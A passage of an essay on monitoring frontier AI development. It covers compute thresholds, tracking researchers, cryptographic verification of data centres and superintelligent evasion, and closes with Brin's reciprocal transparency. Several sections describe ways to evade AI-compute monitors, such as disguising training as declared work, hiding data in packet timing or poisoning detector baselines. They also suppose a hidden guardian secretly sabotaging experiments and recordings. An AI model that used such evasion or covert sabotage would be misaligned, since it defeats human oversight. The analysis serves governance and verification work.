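People might also get around a limit on cluster size by training one AI on many small groups of chips in different places. If 100 groups of 16 chips could work together without losing any time to communication, they would reach 10^24 operations in 15 days, instead of the four years one group would need. If communication took up half their time, they would need a month. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model on chips spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual estimation method. Distributed training had thus passed the draft's monitoring threshold before anyone proposed that threshold. The draft treats chips that work on one job as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were working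 together.

### Watching the researchers

For these reasons the draft restricts research as well as chips. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, distributed training that could escape monitoring, better chip designs, and advances in chip manufacturing. The draft would ban some of this research and allow some under supervision. Countries would also have to stop people from teaching, funding or publishing the banned kind. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

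Scher's team think it may be feasible to track the researchers, because so few work at the frontier. In their 2025 estimates, the number grows quickly if the guardian also monitors researchers beyond the frontier.

| Group | Approximate number of people | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Fewer than 1 in 8 million |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
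| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1 in 117,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 1 in 8,200 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 1 in 820, if there are 10 million |

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. The researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people work and place auditors in some high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and asylum for themselves and their families.

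The draft also mentions a gentler precedent, a centre that several governments set up in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not need to sell their skills. An open guardian could offer AI researchers similar jobs, since researchers with good salaries and interesting work may need less watching than those who have just lost their careers.

Knowing where people work is fairly shallow surveillance. It would probably catch a company with hundreds of staff, but it would be much less use against three friends with a new idea. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Such a project would not stand out by drawing 70 megawatts of power. To find the idea before somebody used it, the guardian might have to read notebooks and private messages. The person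 with the idea might not know it was dangerous, just as Louis Turner did not realize the danger when he wrote his paper on plutonium. The draft would give someone in Turner's position a secure place to report an accidental discovery, but this would help only if they recognized what they had found.

Whistleblowing also works less well against small groups. If each person on a secret project independently has a chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

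1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 1 per cent, a project with 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of exposure, one with 50 people has a 39 per cent chance, and one with five people has a 5 per cent chance. Better algorithms may therefore weaken two checks at once, since a project that needs fewer chips may also need fewer people.

AI systems can do research too. The draft concentrates on training because it is much easier to tell whether chips are training a new AI than what an existing one is working on. In August 2025 it judged that existing AIs were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much, but that judgement is more than a year old. If an ordinary AI service can help invent a better training method, inspectors have a reason to look at what its customers ask it. AI companies already do this to catch people who want help with biological weapons. An open guardian that did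 the same for AI research could screen the conversations of everyone who uses such a service, most of whom have never trained an AI.

On the other hand, watching researchers could delay the day when the guardian has to watch everybody. If a research ban slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.2-fold, a 10^24 task would take about 25 years to fall to 10^22. During those years the guardian would watch perhaps tens of thousands of people fairly closely, but it could leave the owners of gaming computers alone. It is uncertain whether a ban could slow progress that much. A ban would probably stop most open publication, since most scientists obey the law, but would do less to stop a government that secretly paid its own researchers to continue.

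Scher's team accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that having no treaty would be worse, because a private company may then build a superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but a government that wanted to silence an AI scientist could still use a list of them to do so. The team's proposed safeguards are narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, all of which depend on people knowing that the monitoring exists.

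### Could a hidden guardian watch only the chips?

At first a hidden guardian might need little more than existing records. If it could read sales records, electricity bills and satellite images, it could find large data centres without installing new sensors. Secrecy would even help it find small ones, because people who had never heard of a 16-chip limit would have no reason to evade it by buying 15.

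If those records were not enough, the guardian might hide a tracker in the chips. Only a few factories make them, so it would need to tamper in only a few places. But the engineers there routinely compare finished chips with the design, so they would be unusually likely to notice an addition. Network administrators might see traffic they could not explain, as the blogger who tested an Anom phone did. Buyers in countries that already distrust American technology would have a reason to look for a tracker.

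Stopping a project would be harder to hide than finding it. Suppose the guardian secretly prevented anybody from training an AI above a certain size. Companies would keep trying, because nobody had told them not to, and every attempt would fail. If such attempts normally failed half of the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in a million. The companies, their insurers and their investors would discuss the failures with Nvidia. An analyst who plotted the failures against project size would see a cutoff that no law of physics explained. The guardian could spoil the results more subtly, so that larger AIs performed worse than expected, but it would then have to spoil every later experiment as well.

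A hidden guardian also cannot announce a ban on research. If it watched only chips, algorithms would keep improving, and at the rate of threefold a year, a 100-fold safety margin would be gone in 4.2 years. To slow the improvement, it would have to steer researchers away from promising ideas or make their experiments fail. It would therefore have to follow the same tens of thousands of people as the open guardian, closely enough to know what each was about to try. It would also have to watch the colleagues, reviewers and students who might notice the interference.

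The open guardian's advantage is therefore greatest while dangerous AI still needs large data centres, or while a research ban is holding back progress. Once a home computer was enough, either guardian would have to watch nearly everyone. The main remaining differences would be how much of each person's life it saw and whether people could object.

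## Cryptographic proof: checking without seeing everything

Suppose an open guardian wants to know whether a data centre has trained a forbidden AI. It could read everything on the computers, including trade secrets and the private messages of millions of customers. Or the company could prove that it followed the rules and reveal almost nothing else. Cryptographers have worked out several ways to do this, and by late 2026 engineers had built some of them. All of these methods require the company's help, which a hidden guardian cannot ask for.

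### Structured transparency

Bostrom hoped that "structured transparency" would make universal surveillance less intrusive. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for any system that enforces a chosen rule about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. The paper divides the task into five parts, and a secret ballot needs all of them.

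| Part | Meaning | In an election |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can handle information without seeing it | A clerk carries a sealed ballot box to the count |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out the inputs from the result | The totals do not show how any one person voted |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | Officials check each voter against the register |
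| Output verification | The recipient can check the processing | Observers watch the count |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | Two officials hold different keys to the stored ballots |

An election can have some of these without the others. If all 40 voters in a village choose the same candidate, the total reveals how each of them voted, no matter how well the clerks guarded the ballot box.

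Ordinary documents often reveal too much because they bundle facts. A doorman who needs to know whether a customer is over 18 also sees the name and address on her driving licence. Cryptography can let her prove she is over 18 without revealing the rest.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a prediction you leave with a rival in a sealed envelope. The rival cannot read it, and you cannot change it.

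The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Suppose a company wants to commit to the number of chips it used on Monday.

1. It writes down the number and adds a long random string. Without the string, an inspector could fingerprint every number up to 100,000 and see which one matched.
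2. It sends her the fingerprint on Monday night.
3. If she later asks for the record, it hands over the number and the string. She computes the fingerprint herself and compares.

One fingerprint can cover many records. The company fingerprints its records in pairs, then fingerprints the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint is left. With a million records this takes 20 rounds. The company can later reveal a single record, along with 20 other fingerprints that show it belonged to the original set.

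The commitment shows that the company has not changed its records since Monday, but they may have been false to begin with.

### A zero-knowledge proof with envelopes

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a company has ten secret projects in three buildings, and the guardian's rules list 20 pairs of projects that must not share a building. The company wants to prove that it follows the rules without revealing where any project is.

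1. The company labels the buildings A, B and C at random.
2. For each project, it seals the letter of the project's building in an envelope.
3. The inspector picks one of the 20 forbidden pairs at random.
4. The company opens those two envelopes, and she checks that the letters differ.
5. The company destroys the other envelopes, relabels the buildings and starts again.

The inspector sees two different letters each time. Because the labels change in every round, she learns nothing about the buildings from the letters. She could have produced the same list at home by drawing two letters out of a hat each time.

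If the company has put even one forbidden pair together, she has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking it in each round. The chance that the company gets through *n* rounds is therefore at most

(19/20)^*n*,

which is 0.6 per cent after 100 rounds and about one in 28,500 after 200. On a computer, commitments replace the envelopes. Mathematicians can turn many other claims, including the claim that a program ran correctly, into puzzles of this general kind. The company can even do without a live inspector by letting a fingerprint of all the envelopes decide which pairs to open. It then needs more rounds, because a cheat could keep trying in private until it got lucky.

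The proof covers only what is in the envelopes. Somebody still has to check that project 4 is where the company's records put it.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Inspectors under New START could count warheads beneath their covers. Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, inspectors would also need to confirm that the warheads were real, without learning how to build one. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof for this. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea on metal cubes.

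A beam of neutrons passes through the object and makes bubbles in detectors on the far side. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of bubbles is a rough picture of the inside, which the host wants to keep secret. The host therefore adds bubbles to the detectors before the test, out of the inspector's sight. If a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way and 700 behind a genuine warhead, the host puts in 500. After a genuine warhead is tested, every detector holds about 1,200 bubbles, whatever the warhead looks like inside. If the object is a fake with a different structure, some of the counts will differ from that total.

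A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match its fakes. To prevent this, the inspector first chooses a reference warhead that she has reason to trust, such as one from a missile on duty. The host then supplies a set of detectors for each object, and she decides at random which set goes with which object. With one reference and nine fakes, the host's best plan is to prepare nine sets for the fakes and one for the reference. The sets all match with probability 1/10. If they do not, the test might still miss the mismatch 10 per cent of the time, so the host escapes with probability

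1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 19%.

Three independent repetitions would reduce that to 0.7 per cent.

In the experiment, an object identical to the reference gave flat counts, and three altered objects were easy to detect. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by an aluminium one, was borderline. The experiment used no nuclear material, and *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* later described the best protocol as still not fully worked out. The secrecy holds only if the host prepares the detectors honestly. If the host cheats, the wrong counts can reveal something about its warheads, which Philippe and his colleagues think might deter cheating.

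### How a data centre could show what it ran

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting". A company logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the company shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

The log has to be nearly complete. Training an AI at the banned level in the draft treaty described earlier would take about 234 H100 chips for 100 days, or about 560,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for 99.4 per cent of them to rule out such a run. One with 100,000 chips would have to account for 99.94 per cent.

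Inspectors can check the log by random sampling, as nuclear inspectors check containers. The company commits to every record as it goes along. An inspector later picks records at random, and the company gives the original data to a trusted computer, which reruns the work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that falsifies one record in a thousand, however large the data centre is. Such checks suit training, which uses many chip-hours, but would probably miss a single message explaining how to make a virus.

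Checking the work by running it again is difficult because the same AI may answer the same question differently. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one question produced 80 different answers. When they fixed the random numbers an AI uses to choose its words, more than 98 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) matched. With 300 tokens, they could almost always tell the proper model from a cheaper, compressed version.

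Both sides must also trust the computer that does the checking. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests a neutral data centre that both would oversee. Scher and Thiergart call shared computers of this kind "a tall order".

Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area and signs a statement of what it ran. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code before running it on private data. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured machines but 30 to 40 per cent on standard ones, though they work for a company in this business. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that a customer who rents several linked chips cannot yet confirm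 which software controls the network between them. Harack also doubts that confidential computing would withstand a determined attack by America or China.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that doesn't rely on trusting the other side's chips. Every cable into or out of the data centre passes through a sealed monitor that fingerprints the traffic. A glass splitter gives the company a copy of every bit that goes to the inspectors, so the company can confirm that they receive only fingerprints. The monitor also removes places where the company might hide messages, such as the exact timing of packets. The monitor cannot directly stop forbidden work inside the building, but it makes it hard to get the results out secretly. The team had not built one by mid-2026, and expected a demonstration model to take a few engineers several months.

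### What a full proof costs

The strictest method is to prove mathematically that a particular AI produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing the reply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a factor of 41 to 50 for his own system, which comes to 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

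In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical, citing a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token. Sable needs about 0.02 seconds per token for a model more than four times as large, although the two tests were not quite comparable. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them could leak a secret model. FlashProve hides the model, but by default each proof checks only one token.

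A guardian would care more about training than about replies, but proofs of training are less advanced than proofs of replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long proofs of training take by timing the separate operations and adding up the times. If proving a training run took 50 times as much work as the run itself, proving a run on 23,400 chips would take more than a million chips the same length of time. Proving a random 1 per cent of the steps would still take half as much work as the training.

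Inspectors could accept a weaker guarantee instead. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to every intermediate number in a calculation, then reveals a few that the inspector picks. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. However, the inspector sees the numbers she picks and may miss a small change elsewhere.

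### What a hidden guardian cannot ask for

In each of these methods the watched party has something to do.

| Method | What the watched party does | What a hidden guardian would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Fingerprints its records and hands over the fingerprint | Copy the records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Computes the proof from its secret data | Read the secret data |
| Warhead check | Prepares the detectors and presents the warheads | Take its own picture of the inside |
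| Running a sample again | Keeps the original data and supplies what the inspector picks | Record the data as the company uses it |
| Confidential computing | Runs an agreed program and passes on the signed statement | Break into the computer |
| Network monitor | Sends all its traffic through the device | Tap the cables and read the traffic |

Only someone who knows a secret can prove something about it, so if the company does not provide the proof, the guardian has to learn the secret itself. Scher and Thiergart accept that verification needs "some participation from monitored countries". Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks and describe only one, national intelligence, as possibly feasible for a country acting alone.

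Some information is available without anybody's help. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) points out that researchers could build a database of news reports, patents and shipping records without asking any government or AI company. Electricity is a harder case for the argument, because a hidden guardian might install sensors on power cables and detect forbidden training without reading any files. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable. His detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods in which the chip was doing forbidden training, even when he disguised it in five different ways.

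But Kimpson's detector learns what permitted work looks like, so it needs an honest recording of that work from the company. When he added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. A hidden guardian could instead learn from its own chips. Kimpson cites an earlier detector that did this and was 97 per cent accurate on unfamiliar models, though it did much worse against one disguise until its designers added a second test. People who had never heard of the guardian would have little reason to disguise their work, so such a detector might work quite well.

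The current shows that a chip is training something, but not whether the resulting model will read X-rays or take over the world. There are also false alarms. Kimpson had one in 8.8 hours on a single chip, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. An open guardian could check each alarm against the company's log and ask for a proof, but a hidden one would have to look inside the computer.

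Cryptography lets an open guardian watch those who cooperate, and their customers, less closely, but it does not remove every reason to look. The guardian must still search for undeclared activity, as nuclear inspectors do, and it may have to read the files of companies that refuse to take part.

### Asking through somebody else

A hidden guardian could try to get an ordinary institution to ask for the monitoring. Suppose it writes a report under a false name that persuades an insurer that data centres with network monitors lose fewer trade secrets to thieves. The insurer offers those data centres a discount. The guardian then reads the results in the insurer's files and learns only what the companies have agreed to tell the insurer.

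This reply is good but limited. Companies might even provide some proofs unprompted, because customers want to know which AI answered them. Solberg notes that anyone can check a cryptographic proof later without access to the model, so a hidden guardian could too.

However, the insurer can only ask questions that an insurer would plausibly ask. It has good reason to ask about thefts, but its staff would be puzzled if they had to demand proof that nobody was building a superintelligence. If a company refuses to answer, the insurer can charge it more, but the guardian still has to find out what the company is doing. The guardian also has new people to watch, because it must make sure that nobody bribes the insurer's inspectors and that no curious analyst traces the report back to its author.

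A government could ask the right question if a law required it to. But the public would then know the rule and who enforced it, and companies could challenge it in court. The hidden guardian would have created an open inspectorate, which would reduce the surveillance, but only because most of the protection would no longer be secret.

### Looking and then forgetting

The guardian could also read everything, note only whether it was dangerous, and erase the rest. Trask and colleagues give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a suitcase is safe without revealing its contents. If a guardian behaved like the dog, people might reasonably mind it less than a police officer who went through their luggage.

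Proving that information has been deleted is hard because of what Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Once someone has received information, no technical measure stops them from using it as they like. They think this can never be fully solved. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so nobody can tell from the original how many copies exist. To prove that it had forgotten a diary, the guardian would have to show that no machine anywhere held a copy, including machines that only it knew about. A proof that it ran a deletion program would show only that one copy was gone.

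A hidden guardian could prepare some evidence in advance. If it anonymously published a fingerprint of its records every day and revealed itself a century later, historians could confirm that the records were old and that nobody had altered them, but they could not rule out that it had kept a second set of records.

An open guardian can do better if the owner of the data helps. The guardian publishes a program that reads a file and outputs only "safe" or "dangerous". Outside experts inspect the program and the sealed computer it runs on. The owner then encrypts her file so that only that computer can open it. If the computer is sound, the guardian never receives the file and has no copy to delete. She still has to trust that it did not get the file some other way, such as through a camera behind her desk. A hidden guardian cannot offer this protection, because the owner has to know about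 the computer to encrypt her file for it.

Forgetting would also make the guardian worse at its job. One purchase of laboratory equipment may look harmless until the guardian compares it with another from six months before. Unless the guardian keeps enough information to make that comparison, which would mean it hasn't forgotten, it may have to read the person's files again.

### When one side is superintelligent

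All of this assumes that the cryptography works. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American government's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027. Anthropic had published an attack on two of the newer standards in November, but Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack weakens them only slightly.

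Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that this sort of testing makes cryptography stronger. It does so when the people who find a weakness warn everyone else. A hidden guardian that relied on reading other people's data would have a reason to keep quiet about a weakness, leaving it for criminals or a rival AI to find.

A commitment fails if the company can change what it committed to or if the inspector can read it before the company opens it. No commitment can rule out both failures when the two sides have unlimited computing power. If only one message fits the fingerprint, the inspector can try every possible message until she finds it. If several messages fit, the company can find another one and claim it was the original. So where a superintelligent guardian checks a superintelligent rival, the designers have to decide which failure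 would be worse. Protecting against a lying rival matters more for preventing a catastrophe, but it might let the guardian read what the rival's honest neighbours had sealed.

Even a superintelligent machine has limited computing power. Finding two files with the same 256-bit fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, which would take about 11 billion years at 10^21 attempts a second. The danger is that a superintelligence finds a mathematical shortcut, as the AI models did in 2026.

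Some methods give a superintelligent opponent fewer places to look for a weakness. Sable and FlashProve both rely mainly on hash functions. Some older systems, such as zkLLM, use pairings, a more structured kind of mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. Nobody has proved that hash functions are safe either, but they have less structure to exploit. Confidential computing is probably the least likely to survive, because it depends on secret keys inside chips that the opponent may have in its own building. The warhead check needs no difficult mathematics, but a superintelligent inspector might find a way to measure the detectors before the test.

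Random sampling would still work fairly well, because a rival cannot predict fair dice, however clever it is. Inspectors who keep full copies of the records do not need commitments, but they then hold all the data again.

A superintelligent rival might evade inspection without attacking the cryptography. It could truthfully declare a program that looked like a weather forecast and prove that it had run exactly that program, without the inspectors noticing that the program also trained an AI. An attacker could also look for a bug in the software. FlashProve, for example, has a computer-checked proof that its protocol is sound, but the software that carries out the protocol has only been tested.

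People would face the same difficulties in checking an open guardian. It could commit to its rules for examining private records, then prove that each search had followed them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes that small actors can use such tools to audit information they cannot see. But here the guardian would be much better at mathematics than the people checking its proofs. They would be wise to ask for simple proofs as well as elaborate ones, and to roll dice themselves to choose some of the searches to examine.

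## David Brin's alternative: letting the watched watch back

People who check a random sample of a guardian's searches are watching the watcher. David Brin, an American physicist and science-fiction writer, has argued for thirty years that watching the watchers protects freedom better than trying to stop them from watching. He made the case in *Wired* in December 1996 and expanded it in his book *The Transparent Society* (1998).

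### Two cities with the same cameras

The book's opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities of the near future. Both have cameras on every lamp post, and street crime has nearly vanished from both. In one city the pictures go only to the police, while in the other anybody can call up any camera on a wristwatch. A woman walking home late there checks that nobody is waiting around the corner. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows the rules carefully because she knows strangers may be watching. This open city bans cameras from some indoor places, but not from police headquarters, where citizens can look into the camera control room.

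Brin's police-run city resembles a hidden guardian's world in that its residents may not know they are being watched. They may believe official statements that the cameras are gone, when the police have only switched to smaller ones. Residents who believe this think they have privacy, so they do not ask to watch the police in return.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Cameras and databases will keep getting smaller, cheaper and more useful.
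2. Laws against surveillance will therefore not stop powerful people from using them, and will mostly encourage them to hide it.
3. Freedom depends on holding powerful people to account, which requires seeing what they do.
4. So citizens should demand the power to watch the watchers instead of trying to blind them.

Brin calls this *reciprocal transparency*. He says he likes privacy and thinks openness can protect it. Diners in a restaurant rarely stare at one another, partly because the other diners would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a nosy customer could poke a hole in one and stare as long as he liked.

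The evidence for step 2 is mixed. Brin told Peterson (2004), in *Transparent Privacy*, that nothing people did would reduce the growing power of elites to look at them. His example was Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme on searching personal data. He said the public row about it had only driven the same research out of sight. But collection on a huge scale can apparently shrink. Google, whose location records led the police to Okello Chatrie, has since moved those records onto users' own phones, so it can no longer search them all for the police.

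Brin's remedy changes who can see and who can object, but it does not reduce the amount of watching and may greatly increase it. In a police-run city of a million people, one organization watches a million residents. In the open city, every resident can watch every other, which makes almost a trillion possible pairs of watcher and watched. Brin admits that this raises awkward questions, such as whether to bar convicted criminals from a camera network that would let them follow somebody home.

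In a talk for the Foresight Institute, *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin also warned that 51 per cent of the people might use their new powers to suppress the other 49 per cent. He hopes for a culture that despises nosiness more than nonconformity. That is a lot to ask of a culture, and if it fell short, people with unpopular beliefs would suffer first.

In the same talk, Brin discusses the problem behind Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which is that technology may let a small group do enormous damage. He calls this problem "small kills all" and says some Chinese intellectuals use it to argue for central control. He thinks centrally controlled societies are stable but bad at noticing their own mistakes, because most errors come to light when equals criticize each other.

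This is a good argument about mistakes that a society can survive. In the interview with Peterson, Brin distinguished anticipation, the job of professional protectors, from resilience, which ordinary people provide when the professionals fail. He pointed out that on 11 September 2001 private individuals took every action that did any good. But resilience is of little use after a catastrophe that kills everybody, so Brin's society would still need somebody to do what the guardian does. He accepts that such a society needs skilled protectors, and wants citizens to supervise them.

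### Sousveillance

The Canadian engineer Steve Mann, who has built and worn cameras and computers since he was young, coined *sousveillance*, the usual word for people recording those who hold power over them. "Surveillance" comes from the French for watching from above, and Mann replaced *sur* ("over") with *sous* ("under").

In 2003 Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman described taking wearable cameras into places, such as department stores, that already filmed their customers. People often accepted ordinary people filming other ordinary people. Security staff were less accepting when the researchers used a projector to show them footage of themselves.

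Brin (2005), in *David Brin on transparency, sousveillance and reciprocal accountability*, wrote that Mann's sousveillance movement went further than he had intended and "kind of creeps me out", but that he would prefer even that to a world where everyone is blind. He worried less about the FBI seeing people than about the FBI avoiding being seen. He later adopted the word "sousveillance" himself. Carson, in *How Do We Stop Big Brother?*, reports a speech in which Brin told a conference of privacy professionals that the answer to surveillance was to look back rather than to forbid looking.

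### Schneier's objection

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied to Brin in March 2008 with *Privacy and Power*, which argues that equal disclosure does not help when the two sides already have unequal power. If a police officer demands your identity card, he can search databases for your name, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing his card gives you no comparable power. Likewise, a patient whose doctor tells her to undress gains little by asking the doctor to undress first.

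Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent, so that new information is worth more to people who are already powerful. For example, suppose an officer with an exponent of 3 and a citizen with an exponent of 1 each start with one unit of information and get a second by looking at the other.

| Who can look | Value to the officer | Value to the citizen | Officer's advantage |
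|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Only the officer | 8 | 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Only the citizen | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

Mutual disclosure is worse for the citizen than mutual privacy, as Schneier says, but better than letting only the officer look. So Brin has to assume that nothing can stop the officer from looking, and Schneier has to reject that assumption.

Schneier would choose the bottom row. He wants cameras pointed at the police and at offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he thinks forced openness is generally bad for ordinary people. Brin answered the same year in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*. He asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to watch, and expects the powerful to write the rules and exploit every exception. He challenges readers to name one time in history when elites let others stop them from seeing.

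That is too strong, because courts do make the police get warrants, and some investigations stop when a judge refuses one. Schneier's premise is partly true of human police forces, but it would not be true of a guardian, which has to look to do its job. For a guardian, the choice is between the second and third rows, and there Brin is right that watching back helps.

But this matters less when the watcher is more powerful. If a guardian's exponent were 10, its advantage would be 1,024 to 1 when only it could watch and 512 to 1 when both sides could. Letting people watch back would still halve the advantage, but hardly anyone would notice.

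Brin's best reply to Schneier is that citizens do not have to face powerful people alone. They can join campaign groups and pool their influence, which he describes as raising their common "Schneier exponent". In the example, citizens who raised their exponent to 3 this way would match the officer. Citizens can also set elites against each other, as when regulators pursue companies or trial lawyers sue them.

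Schneier describes a case that supports both men. Erik Crespo, aged 17, was arrested in 2005 over a shooting in a New York lift, and secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury. The recording helped Crespo only because a court that did not answer to the detective was willing to act on it.

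Brin exaggerates how reliably this happens. He writes that judges throw out the arrests of people who film the police "every time". On his *transparency page*, he says top American courts established an absolute right to record officers in public, citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*. In that case, police had arrested a man for filming them on Boston Common. A federal appeals court, not the Supreme Court, ruled in his favour in 2011, but it allowed reasonable restrictions on filming.

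### Do officials behave better on record?

The best experiments on this question have tested police body cameras. An early one made the cameras look very effective. In 2012 and 2013, researchers in Rialto, California, randomly chose which of 988 shifts officers would work with cameras. Barak Ariel, William Farrar and Alex Sutherland reported in 2015 that officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on a similar number without them. Complaints fell by about 90 per cent compared with the year before.

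However, with only 25 incidents, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine if the cameras had made no difference. The fall in complaints was measured against an earlier year, not between the randomly chosen shifts, so something other than the cameras may have caused it.

The trial in Washington, DC, was much larger. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock, who published the results in 2019, worked with the city's police to give cameras to about 1,200 of 2,224 officers, chosen at random. They used official records to follow both groups for at least seven months, comparing how often officers used force, how often civilians complained about them, other police activity and what happened in court. The differences were very small and could easily have been due to chance.

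This does not prove that cameras never work. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so they may have been filmed too. The figures for use of force also came from police reports, so if cameras made officers use less force but report it more honestly, the two effects could have cancelled out. Even so, a change as large as the one in Rialto would have been hard to miss.

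Who controls the camera may matter more than whether there is one. In 2016 Ariel and his colleagues combined ten randomized trials of police body cameras and found no overall effect on force. When they divided the results by how well officers had followed the rules, they found that force fell by 37 per cent where officers kept their cameras on and told people about them, but rose by 71 per cent where officers chose when to record. The researchers had not randomly assigned officers to follow or ignore the rules, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the difference in force. A review of 30 studies by Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2020) also found no consistent effect on force, though officers with cameras received fewer complaints.

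Body cameras are also a poor model of Brin's open city, because the police usually keep the footage and decide who sees it. A bystander's phone is a closer match, but the evidence on its effects is weaker because researchers cannot randomly assign bystanders to police encounters. Gregory Brown surveyed 231 front-line officers in Toronto and Ottawa for a study published in 2016, and many said they used less force because the public might film them. Their accounts may be accurate, but people sometimes misjudge their own behaviour.

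The killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020 shows that filming can fail to restrain an official and still make him answer for what he did. Derek Chauvin knelt on Floyd's neck for about nine minutes while a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed him from a few steps away. He could see her, and his colleagues were wearing body cameras. The police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". Frazier posted her video that night, and a jury convicted Chauvin of murder the next year.

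Public attention can also make officials do less of their job. In 2020 Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer studied federal investigations of American police departments. In five cities where the investigation followed a killing that had attracted wide attention, they estimated almost 900 additional murders over two years. They thought the most likely reason was that the police had sharply reduced their contact with the public. Investigations that did not follow such a killing tended to be followed by less crime. An open guardian would not pull back out of resentment, but it might have reason to intervene too rarely if the public punished it for every mistaken intervention and never noticed the disasters it prevented.

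### Looking back at a guardian

A hidden guardian rules out reciprocity, since people can't watch something they don't know exists. Mann's kind of sousveillance would also make it harder for the guardian to hide, because the more people record officials, machines and accidents, the more of them have evidence that could expose it. In a society like Brin's open city, a hidden guardian would therefore have to watch far more people to avoid discovery, or tamper with their recordings.

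An open guardian could let the public check how it watches them, for example by publishing a record of every search and the reason for it, and by giving an independent body the power to investigate. Brin proposed something similar for the American government in his interview with Peterson. Each large agency has an inspector general who checks that it obeys the law but reports to the head of that agency. Brin wanted all the inspectors general to report instead to a single inspector general of the United States, who would not answer to the president.

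Reading the guardian's records would not require an enormous staff. If one search in a thousand were abusive, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But if a superintelligence could disguise abusive searches so well that reviewers recognized only one in a hundred, they would need to read about 300,000 searches to have the same chance of catching one.

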